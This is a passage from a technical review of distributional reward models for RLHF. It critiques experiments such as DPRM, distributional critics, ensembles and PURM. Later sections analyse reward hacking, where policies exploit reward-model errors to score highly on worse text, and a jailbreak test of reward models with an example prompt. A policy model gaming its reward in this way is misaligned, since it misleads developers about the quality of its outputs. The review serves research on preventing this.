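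The effect can be large. While the policy stays close to the reference model, the optimal policy's KL divergence from it is roughly the variance of the rewards divided by 2β². If a scalar model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and DPRM's expected rewards have one of 0.5, the scalar model's optimal policy has about 16 times the KL divergence. A difference in quality between the two policies could then reflect only how far each has moved from the reference model. Dorka trained two policies from one reward model, one with the mean and one with the exponential utility, using a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Sharing the reward model removes many other differences, but switching from the mean to the utility also changes the reward scale.

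If entropic risk uses the same β as the KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β in both places. The policy moves further from the reference model and also becomes more cautious. Someone who lowers β to let the policy learn faster would therefore also make it more cautious without meaning to.

Limits on the reward also restrict how much a policy can gain from scoring errors. Bradley–Terry scores have no upper or lower limit, so if good answers score about 2, a policy might produce odd text that scores 12, and PPO would reinforce that text for the extra 10 points. DPRM's expected reward can't exceed 1, so if good answers already earn 0.5, a scoring error can add at most 0.5.

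A ceiling on the reward also limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so the optimal policy must raise the average reward by at least the size of its penalty. Its KL divergence therefore can't exceed the gain in average reward divided by β. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the smallest policy had an average reward of about 0.26 before PPO, calculated from DPRM's predicted shares. The largest possible gain was 0.74, so at β = 0.1 the divergence could be at most 7.4.

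The ceiling limits how much the policy can gain from reward hacking but doesn't prevent it, because the policy can still find bad text that DPRM scores close to 1. A scalar model would have the same protection if a developer restricted its scores to a fixed range. In DPRM's reward table, a moderately helpful and harmless response earns only 0.5 less than the best possible score but 3.5 more than the worst, so the policy gains far more from avoiding harm than from improving an already acceptable response. A scalar model trained on the same average ratings would also reward responses this way.

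### Distributional critics

Li and colleagues suggest that future work could train the policy on the distribution itself, without converting it to a single reward. They point to distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only their mean. In PPO, the critic would naturally make such predictions, and several research groups have since built distributional critics for language models. These critics predict how an unfinished response might turn out, depending on the tokens that the policy writes next, whereas a reward model's distribution describes how people might rate a finished response.

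*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic that predicts 200 quantiles of the future reward at each token. The reward is still one number, which the method adds to every quantile. It then calculates an advantage for each quantile and passes the average to the policy update. These steps only add and multiply by constants, so the average equals the ordinary advantage calculated from the critic's mean prediction. The distribution therefore affects the policy only by changing how well the critic learns the mean.

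DVPO scored higher than ordinary PPO in three settings, all with unreliable rewards.

| Training data | Starting model | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, with a learned reward model | 86.3 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| Science questions | 34.6 | 37.3 | 39.6 |
| Mathematics | 34.6 | 34.7 | 39.7 |

In dialogue, the setting closest to RLHF, DVPO gained only 0.5 points over the starting model. In mathematics, more than half of its lead over PPO comes from one of the seven benchmarks, the AIME 2024 contest, which has just 30 problems. The critic's loss also contains several terms that shape the tails of the distribution. When Zhu and colleagues switched off the control on tail risk in the science setting, the score fell to 36.4, below PPO's, so the quantiles alone do not explain the gain. *DFPO*, a successor by Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2026), replaces the separately predicted quantiles with a network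 that gradually transforms random noise into samples of the future reward. It also starts from a single reward per response.

A more controlled experiment suggests that distributional critics can help for reasons unrelated to risk. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces PPO's scalar critic with one that spreads its prediction over 101 bins, and trains it with cross-entropy to match a small bell curve around the observed value. PPO uses only the mean of the predicted distribution, and the rest of the training stays the same. On five sets of mathematics problems, the average success rate rose from 15.9% with the scalar critic to 18.7%.

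The rewards in this experiment were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean determines the whole distribution. A mean of 0.3, for example, implies a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure. A critic with two bins can represent this exactly, but it scored 15.5%. A 101-bin critic trained without the bell curve scored 14.9% when each target fell in a single bin, and 17.6% when the target was split between two neighbouring bins. The gain seems to depend on how the targets affect training. *Start Classifying* attributes it to easier optimisation and better-calibrated predictions. The scalar critic predicted rewards that were too high for attempts that were likely to fail. On AIME 2024 problems, its average advantage was −0.60 for wrong answers and +0.23 for right ones, while the new critic's averages were nearly equal in size.

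Results outside language models support the same conclusion. *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) applies PPO to conservation planning and reports that a quantile critic improved outcomes and training efficiency without a risk penalty. Adding a CVaR objective did not help, because the outcomes varied too little.

Other methods use more of the distribution. DistRLVR, from *Beyond Scalar Critics* by Liu, Chen and colleagues, adjusts the advantages according to the tails of the critic's distribution, and it improved on PPO by 24.1% overall on mathematics benchmarks. Unlike DVPO, it can give different advantages to two situations with the same mean. *DisPPO* reports gains from a quantile-based version of PPO on several tasks, including training on human preferences. *Q♯* (2025) replaces PPO with a method that derives the policy from the distribution of rewards the reference model would receive. The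 optimal policy depends on the average of exp(r/β), so the shape of the distribution matters even though the aim is only to maximise expected reward under a KL penalty.

DVPO, DFPO, DistRLVR and the critic in *Start Classifying* all learn from one reward per response, so none of them carries out Li and colleagues' proposal in full. A critic could learn from DPRM's predicted ratings instead, but its predictions would mix uncertainty about what the policy will write with people's disagreement about the result. Suppose an unfinished response is equally likely to become A or B, and the critic should predict a rating of 0.5 with probability 50%, 1 with probability 45% and −3 with probability 5%. The 5% combines the 50% chance that the policy writes B with people's disagreement about B. If PPO used only the mean, 0.55, the policy would again be indifferent to disagreement. To make the policy avoid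 contested responses, the developer would still have to choose a cautious rule and decide whether to apply it to each finished response or to everything the policy might write.

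## Do the resulting policies write responses that more people prefer?

They may, but there is little evidence. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing PPO using DPRM with PPO using a Bradley–Terry reward model. Human judges clearly preferred the responses from the policy trained with one version of DPRM. The other two versions showed smaller gains or none, and both often lost to Bradley–Terry when a language model was the judge. DPRM also learned from more informative labels, so even the successful version's results don't show that predicting a distribution helps. Later experiments found small gains that more accurate estimates of the mean reward could explain.

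### The DPRM experiment

All the reward models were OPT-1.3B, a small model from an older Meta family. Li and colleagues trained OPT-2.7B, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B as policies and compared five versions of each. One had supervised fine-tuning but no PPO. The other four had PPO, one with a Bradley–Terry reward model and three with a DPRM trained on cross-entropy, a Wasserstein loss or the optimal transport loss.

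Li and colleagues trained the DPRMs for 20 passes over 24,000 simulated rating distributions, 16,000 for responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 8,000 for those from the harmlessness part. They kept the checkpoint with the best evaluation result, then ran PPO for one pass with responses of up to 512 tokens.

In the main test, a judge saw five responses to the same prompt, one from each arm in random order, and picked the best. A commercial language model did most of the judging, in seven roles that included a scientist, a teenager and a chief executive. For Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues repeated the test with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which they had not used for PPO, and added human judges. The table gives each arm's percentage of first places, averaged over the seven roles for the simulated judges. If all five arms were equally good, each would get 20%.

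| Policy and judges | No PPO | Bradley–Terry | DPRM, cross-entropy | DPRM, Wasserstein | DPRM, transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, simulated | 10.9 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 17.7 | 28.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, simulated | 15.2 | 22.7 | 19.5 | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, simulated | 14.7 | 18.3 | 18.0 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, new prompts, simulated | 14.5 | 20.7 | 16.7 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, new prompts, human | 13.6 | 17.0 | 17.8 | 21.9 | 29.7 |

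The transport version came first in every row and in 27 of the 28 results for individual roles. The other versions did not reliably beat Bradley–Terry. On OPT-6.7B, all seven simulated judges chose the Bradley–Terry response more often than the Wasserstein one, and six chose it more often than the cross-entropy one, but on Llama-2-7B with familiar prompts, all seven preferred Wasserstein to Bradley–Terry. The cross-entropy version trailed Bradley–Terry on average in all four simulated tests, so training on rating distributions was not enough to produce a better policy.

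The reported percentages imply about 500 judgments per role on the familiar prompts (11.62%, for example, is 58 out of 499), although Li and colleagues describe a test set of 1,000. With about 500 judgments, each role's share has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points. Averaging over the seven roles reduces this error only partly, because they all judged the same responses.

Counting only first places may also have understated the preference for DPRM responses. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the DPRM style and the three DPRM policies write nearly identical responses. Each would then get about 20% of first places, while Bradley–Terry could get up to 40%. The simulated judges ranked all five responses, so Li and colleagues could have counted how often each DPRM response ranked above the Bradley–Terry one, but they report only which response came first.

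### DPRM as the judge

Li and colleagues also used a trained DPRM to estimate how people would rate each policy's responses. They don't specify which of the three versions they used. For OPT-2.7B, the predicted share of "helpful and harmless" ratings was 23.5% before PPO, 24.2% after PPO with Bradley–Terry and 30.0% after PPO with the transport version.

This is weak evidence of better responses, because PPO trained the DPRM policies to raise a score of this kind and the Bradley–Terry policy to raise a different one. The result mainly confirms that PPO raised the score it was optimizing.

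The predicted shares also conflict with the simulated judges' choices. By DPRM's measure, PPO with Bradley–Terry lowered the OPT-2.7B policy's expected reward from 0.26 to 0.24, yet the judges picked the Bradley–Terry policy's responses twice as often as those of the policy without PPO. The cross-entropy policy had the highest expected reward, 0.43, but won less often than the Bradley–Terry policy.

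On Llama-2-7B, the policy trained with the cross-entropy DPRM had a lower expected reward (0.55) than the model before PPO (0.58). Either PPO failed for that policy, or the cross-entropy DPRM scores responses quite differently from the DPRM used for evaluation. In both cases, DPRM scores are a poor guide to which policy people would prefer.

### Other explanations for the gain

The DPRM arms had an advantage in their labels, which combined the annotators' choices, all that Bradley–Terry training uses, with a commercial language model's estimates of how good the responses were. A scalar reward model trained on the averages of those ratings would have had the same advantage. Li and colleagues don't state which comparisons the Bradley–Terry model was trained on, or how many.

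The added ratings can also differ from human opinion. In one HH-RLHF conversation about learning to play horseshoes, the human annotator chose a reply that gives a horseshoe's dimensions over one that recommends lighter horseshoes for beginners. When Li and colleagues asked a language model to compare the two replies in the role of a machine learning engineer, it favoured the rejected one as more concise and more useful to a beginner. DPRM learns some of these preferences along with the human choices.

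The model that labelled the training data may also have judged the policies. Li and colleagues use the same name for both models and gave them the same personas and definitions of helpfulness. If they were the same model, all three DPRM policies were trained indirectly on their judge's preferences. That advantage would make the cross-entropy version's defeats by Bradley–Terry more striking.

On familiar prompts, the transport version beat the Wasserstein version by 8 to 11 points, but beat Bradley–Terry by only 4 to 10. The gap between the transport and Wasserstein versions is harder to explain, because DPRM's transport loss with plain distance as its cost is the Wasserstein distance of order 1. The two versions can differ only if the Wasserstein one used another order, such as squared distances, or another cost. Li and colleagues explain that the Wasserstein distance is a special case of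 optimal transport, but they don't say which order they used.

If the two losses are nearly equivalent, much of that gap is probably due to chance, and chance differences that large could also explain the lead over Bradley–Terry. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would settle the matter. They apparently trained one reward model per loss and used it for all three policies, so a reward model that turned out better by chance would have helped all three. Winning with all three is therefore weaker evidence than three independent wins would be.

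Li and colleagues don't give the KL coefficient or say how far each policy moved from its starting point, so the transport policy may have done better simply because it moved a more suitable distance. They state that the evaluation excluded irrelevant factors such as length, but the judging prompt doesn't mention length, and they report no average lengths. A judge biased towards longer answers could have favoured whichever policy wrote the most.

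### The human judges

The human evaluation is the strongest evidence for DPRM because people judged the responses, rather than the reward model or the labelling model. They chose the transport policy's response 29.7% of the time and the Bradley–Terry policy's 17.0% of the time. When they chose one of these two, they chose the transport policy's response 64% of the time.

The human results also make it less likely that the transport version led because the labeller and judge shared preferences. On the same prompts, it beat Bradley–Terry by 8 points with simulated judges and by 13 with human judges. All three DPRM versions beat Bradley–Terry with human judges, though the cross-entropy version did so by less than one point.

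How much weight these figures deserve depends on the number of judgments, which Li and colleagues don't report. If two responses get shares p and q of n independent judgments, the standard error of the gap is

√((p + q − (p − q)²) / n).

About 110 judgments would be enough to distinguish the transport version's lead from chance at the 95% level. The Wasserstein version's lead of 4.9 points would need about 620, and the cross-entropy version's lead of 0.8 points about 21,000. So the human test may well show that people preferred one policy, but it can hardly show that all three DPRM versions improve on Bradley–Terry. More judges also would not remove the effects of better labels or a lucky training run.

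Li and colleagues also don't describe the judges' backgrounds or say how different groups voted. DPRM is meant to serve a varied population, and its overall share of votes can rise while some groups get worse responses. The researchers acknowledge that labels from a language model carry its biases, and they recommend collecting ratings in more categories from real people of different cultures, ages and occupations.

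### Can simulated personas stand in for people?

Each of DPRM's personas is a sentence or two long. The artist, for instance, is 35, has no formal education, is unconventional and cares little for possessions. Such descriptions invite stereotyped answers. In the horseshoe example, the language model playing a strict scientist preferred the reply with the measurements, on the grounds that precise detail suits a scientific approach, but real scientists who want to play horseshoes may not care about that detail.

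Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested how well language models reproduce the ratings of demographic groups. In their data, 971 people gave 43,402 ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite a text is, on a five-point scale. They asked 23 open-weight models to rate the same texts, with and without a description of the rater's gender, age, race or education. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five ratings with the ratings from the matching group.

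In one example, four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment that attacks politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Both groups averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. The men all chose the second or third level, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle level and one found it very offensive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model came close to the men's ratings when answering as a man. When answering as a woman, it put 84% of the probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the top level, for an average of about 0.05. Four raters per group are too few to measure the error precisely, but the model's predictions matched neither the women's average nor their disagreement.

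Across the whole dataset, the models' predictions without a description were closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Adding a description had little effect on average for instruction-tuned models, but it moved predictions towards the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. Descriptions that combined two traits made this worse. The models without instruction tuning did not show the same pattern, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the cause.

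These findings don't transfer directly to DPRM, which used characters instead of demographic groups, a commercial model instead of open ones, and judgments of helpfulness and harm. But they suggest that asking a language model to imagine a diverse crowd can make its labels less representative of the people the crowd is meant to include. Human evaluation of only the final policies would not reveal this unless it reported results by group.

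One possible defence of using personas is that PPO needs only DPRM's mean. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reviews mixed and negative results on persona prompting and argues that a group's average judgment is much easier to estimate than the full range of opinions within it. Personas might then give useful rewards even if they misjudge how much people disagree.

DPRM's reward table limits this defence because it makes the average reward sensitive to rare objections. Suppose the personas all find a response helpful and harmless, but 5% of real people find it unhelpful and harmful. The expected reward is then too high by 0.2, as large an error as mistaking 40% of "moderately helpful" ratings for "helpful" ones.

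### Later tests of the mean reward

A later PPO experiment avoids some of these problems. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, built a reward model that turns random noise, step by step, into scores for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Repeated sampling gives a distribution that can have several peaks. For PPO, they averaged the scores over 32 samples and then over the 19 attributes, so the policy again received only a mean.

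The study compared the diffusion model with two scalar reward models, FsfairX and ArmoRM. FsfairX was trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Like the diffusion model, ArmoRM rates 19 attributes, but it predicts one number for each and weights these numbers according to the prompt. All three build on the same network of about 8 billion parameters, and the diffusion model and ArmoRM learned their attribute scores from the same data. The policies all started from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same 62,880 prompts. GPT-4.1 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and on Arena-Hard v2, which compares responses to difficult prompts with those of a much stronger model.

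| Reward model used in PPO | Average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| ArmoRM | 62.3 | 71.5 | 1.0 |
| FsfairX | 64.3 | 73.6 | 1.3 |
| Diffusion reward model | 66.2 | 74.8 | 2.0 |

The diffusion model produced the best policy, but most of the improvement came from PPO. With FsfairX, PPO raised the MT-Bench score by 14.2 points, and switching to the diffusion model added 1.2. Wang and colleagues report one result per reward model and list no KL coefficient among their training settings, so differences in reward scale or variation between runs could explain the 1.2-point gap. The Arena-Hard scores are too close to zero to be very informative.

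The policies rank in the same order on MT-Bench as their reward models do on accuracy. The simplest explanation is that the diffusion model estimated the average better, perhaps because it has a 12-million-parameter head on top of the frozen network, while FsfairX has only a small scoring layer.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the predicted spread improves the choice of a response. They had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 candidates, first by the mean and then by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. Using the spread raised scores on these selection benchmarks in every setting they tested, by between 0.06 and 0.38 points. These gains are tiny, and they are not direct evidence about PPO.

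The spread did reflect some real disagreement between people, though with many false alarms. In a dataset where several people had rated the same responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, 43% of the responses had ratings at least two points apart. The diffusion model predicted separate clusters of scores for 63% of the responses with both high and low ratings, and for 38% of those whose ratings were at most one point apart. For helpfulness, its predicted distributions were closer to people's ratings than those of a baseline that gave every response the same distribution. For correctness, the baseline was slightly better on two of the three measures.

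A distributional loss can also make the mean reward more accurate when the base model and training data stay the same. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on comparisons to predict a mean and standard deviation, much as mean-and-variance DPL does. The predicted means ranked 84.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, against 82.9% for a Bradley–Terry model and 84.8% for the average of five Bradley–Terry models. Sun and colleagues report that their model also led to a higher peak win rate in RLHF, but they subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the mean, so that result doesn't isolate the benefit of a better mean.

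*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model on comparisons to predict a distribution over a fixed set of ratings, and reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models. This gain is harder to attribute to predicting a distribution, because many of the earlier models use a different base model and different training data.

### Expected ratings in GRPO

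Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared expected ratings with single ratings in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions, with other language models as judges rating each response against a list of criteria. A single rating is the whole number that a judge normally gives. An expected rating is the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a judge that assigns 60% to 4 and 40% to 3 gives 3.6. These probabilities describe the judge's uncertainty about its own rating, not disagreement among people. When two judges rate a response, the one with the narrower distribution gets more weight.

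The results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, don't favour expected ratings on their own.

| Reward in GRPO | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, single rating | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini, single rating | 0.339 |
| Both, expected ratings | 0.330 |
| Both, single ratings, ignoring disputed responses | 0.295 |
| Both, expected ratings, ignoring disputed responses | 0.364 |

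Policies trained on expected ratings from both judges scored slightly lower than those trained with either judge alone. They scored highest when GRPO also ignored responses on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. With that rule, policies trained on expected ratings scored 6.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than those trained on single ratings. The comparison may be inexact, because Liu and colleagues describe using a ten-point scale for single ratings and a five-point scale for expected ones.

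GPT-4o-mini was both a judge in training and the grader on HealthBench, an overlap like the one that may have affected DPRM. Here the researchers checked whether the overlap affected the results by having a model from another family regrade the responses, and the combined method still came first.

Variation between training runs is a more serious concern. With another pair of judges, Liu and colleagues varied how much the judges could disagree before GRPO ignored a response. On a smaller set of HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 0.314 with no responses ignored, 0.273 with 2% ignored, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. The drop at 2% and rise at 5% have no obvious explanation, so differences of several points may be training noise. On the science questions, they trained with five random seeds, and the combined method scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that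 was not statistically significant.

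## Do they give fewer harmful responses and less reward hacking?

Distributional preference learning (DPL) may reduce harmful responses and reward hacking if PPO uses a cautious reward instead of the mean, but the evidence is limited. In one test, ranking responses by a low quantile from one version of DPL favoured harmful responses about half as often as ranking them by a scalar score, but the test involved no trained policy. Sun and colleagues trained policies with PPO and found that their uncertainty penalty delayed reward hacking, but they report no repeated runs. However, a cautious reward can favour refusals and let a small group veto a response that helps everyone else.

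### Jailbroken responses

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful response. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, for example by requesting a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. An article that lists the tools is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Annotators judging helpfulness would disagree with those judging harmlessness, so DPL should give the article a wide distribution of scores.

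Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts. Each pair has one response from ChatGPT and one from Claude, and one of the two is safe and the other harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which the reward model agrees with the annotator. The reward models are the Llama-2-7B models trained on HH-RLHF, and the combined data include GPT-3.5's labels for the opposite objective.

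| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 0.01 quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 0.01 quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

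When responses were ranked by their mean scores, both DPL models scored the harmful response higher more often than the scalar model did. Predicting a distribution therefore helped only when the researchers ranked responses by the 0.01 quantile instead. For a normal distribution, this quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. For example, if the harmful response has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the safe one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7, their quantiles are −1.83 and −1.63, so the safe response ranks higher despite its lower mean.

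Of the 187 pairs, the scalar model scored the harmful response higher in 47, the mean-and-variance quantile in 38 and the categorical quantile in 25. If the models' mistakes were independent, the standard error of each difference from the scalar model would be about 8 pairs. The mean-and-variance quantile's improvement of 9 pairs could easily be chance, but the categorical quantile's improvement of 22 probably isn't.

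A developer can also reduce the jailbreak rate without a distributional model by giving harmlessness more weight. The simplest way is to choose at random, for each comparison, between the combined scalar model and the harmlessness model. Using the harmlessness model 55% of the time would match the categorical quantile's 13.4% jailbreak rate, but helpfulness accuracy would drop to 58%, much lower than the quantile's. A weighted sum of separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores would be a stronger baseline, though it requires knowing which objective each annotator used.

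The relabelling also favoured DPL, because it stopped harmful prompts from revealing the labelling objective. A scalar model trained on the original data might have resisted jailbreaks better.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained no policy. Their jailbreak rate measures how a reward model ranks two responses that other chatbots had already written. PPO would instead train the policy to raise the reward quantile of its own responses. The policy could do this by writing less divisive responses, or by finding harmful ones to which DPL wrongly assigns a narrow distribution.

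### Training a policy with a risk-averse reward

Dorka did train policies, but with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which, unlike PPO, has no critic. In this experiment, the policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage was its reward minus the other's. For example, rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 would give advantages of +0.2 and −0.2.

Both policies started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model fine-tuned on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, and they learned from the same quantile reward model. One policy received the mean as its reward. The other, risk-averse policy received the exponential utility, which gives low ratings extra weight. At the end of training, the two policies had similar expected rewards, but the risk-averse policy had higher predicted rewards from the 5th to the 25th percentile.

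Dorka concludes that the risk-averse policy writes fewer very poor responses. The percentiles don't quite show this, because they describe the predicted range of ratings for a single response. Their average can rise because most responses become slightly less divisive, even if the number of terrible responses stays the same. All the measurements also come from the reward model used to train the policies, so the result mainly confirms that training raised the part of the distribution the utility emphasises. Whether people would find fewer responses harmful remains untested.

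### How reward hacking develops

A policy's score from its own reward model can keep rising while its responses get worse, so evaluating the policy requires an independent measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used 90% of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models and the rest to test them. They then trained policies with PPO against a proxy and scored the responses with the gold model.

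The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score approximately follows

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is e times larger. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that travels about 7.4 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained.

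Larger proxies had nearly the same a but a smaller b, which delays and raises the peak. If a is 0.6, for example, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 55 and raises the best gold score from 0.82 to 1.48. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It had the same effect as stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that a similar rise and fall appears in methods that optimise the policy directly, without a reward model.

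Noise in the proxy explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting responses that score 2 points higher on the proxy then raises the gold score by 1 point on average, because half of the apparent gain is noise. The gold score never falls under these assumptions, so a decline requires other kinds of error, such as the proxy badly overrating some responses.

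The experiment also shows that reward hacking can occur without disagreement in the labels. The gold model always chose the response it scored higher, so its labels never conflicted. A distributional reward model that perfectly captured disagreement would have predicted no spread, and penalizing the spread would have had no effect. For such a penalty to prevent this kind of reward hacking, the spread must reflect the reward model's uncertainty about the gold model's score.

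### Ensembles of scalar reward models

An ensemble is the usual way to estimate a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a variance penalty. Suppose four models give a nonsensical response 0 and the fifth gives it 15, while all five give an ordinary response 2. The nonsensical response has the higher mean, 3 to 2, but the ordinary response has the higher lowest score and, unless the variance penalty is very small, the higher penalized mean.

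The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences provided the gold score. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels to simulate disagreement between annotators. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation under PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited how much the policy improved.

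This is stronger evidence than most studies of distributional reward models provide. The main PPO results average three training runs, and each method used the KL coefficient that gave it the best final gold score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also averaged three PPO runs and found that three scoring heads on one shared network reduced over-optimisation and used much less computing power than three full reward models.

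The gold model in these experiments is still a neural network and may have flaws similar to those of the proxy models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and also looked for specific kinds of reward hacking. They pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

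The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On a summarisation task, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different responses more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, and PPO increased disagreement as the policy changed.

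Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than those with different fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single reward models. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble worked worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Even the best ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

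These results suggest a weakness in single-network distributional reward models. The mean and the spread come from the same pretrained representation, so a flaw in that representation can make the mean wrong while keeping the spread small. An ensemble whose members were pretrained separately might reveal the error through disagreement between them.

### Errors that all the models share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement within an ensemble can miss the most serious errors. In the simplest version of their analysis, each reward model's error is a shared part c plus an individual part u. With J models, the error of the average score has variance

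Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected disagreement between the models is (J − 1)/J · Var(u). The shared part doesn't affect disagreement at all.

They also bound how much the average score can overrate the chosen response when a developer samples K responses and picks the one with the highest average. For bell-shaped errors with variance v, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v · log K), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The table applies these formulas to five reward models whose individual errors have a variance of 1.

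| Variance of the shared error | Disagreement | Variance of the average's error | Bound for best of 10 | Bound for best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.35 | 4.70 |

Disagreement is the same in both rows, but the variance of the average's error is six times as large in the second. Adding reward models would reduce that variance from 1.2 towards 1, but not below 1. Searching harder raises the bound in both cases. The bounds apply to picking the best of several responses. They don't directly predict what happens under PPO, although PPO also searches for high-scoring responses.

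Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates long responses by 1 point, the scores are the same as if long responses really were 1 point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an automatic check of the answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that training on an ensemble with a shared bias still leads to a stable policy, but that policy is optimal for the ensemble's biased average.

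Another approach is to penalise unfamiliar responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the reward model's internal representation of a response with its representations of responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. If a feature normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, a response that differs from the mean by 1 is 10 standard deviations away and receives a large penalty. This can catch strange text that every member of an ensemble would overrate, but not errors on familiar text, such as a modest preference for long answers.

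*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward to account for both the model's ignorance and uncertainty about human preferences. UARM similarly reduces the advantage of uncertain responses. Such penalties depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, as Hahami and colleagues stress for their entropic rule. Stronger PPO optimisation increases the pressure towards responses for which that estimate is wrong.

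### PURM's likelihood and measure of uncertainty

PURM, the probabilistic reward model of Sun and colleagues, tries to capture both disagreement and ignorance with a single network. It predicts a normal distribution for each response, as mean-and-variance DPL does, but differs in what happens after drawing the two rewards. In DPL the higher draw always wins, whereas PURM applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference:

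P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[σ(z)], where z ~ N(μ₁ − μ₂, s₁² + s₂²).

Training estimates this average by sampling values of z. If the mean rewards differ by 1 and the reward difference has a standard deviation of 1, PURM predicts that 70% of annotators will choose the better response, while DPL predicts 84%. With no spread, PURM becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and predicts 73%. The logistic function also gives PURM a fixed unit of reward, which DPL lacks. But as with DPL, the labels contain little information about the spread.

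Sun and colleagues don't use the standard deviation as their measure of uncertainty. They argue that a wide distribution can still be certain if it lies far from the others. Instead, they measure how much two distributions overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

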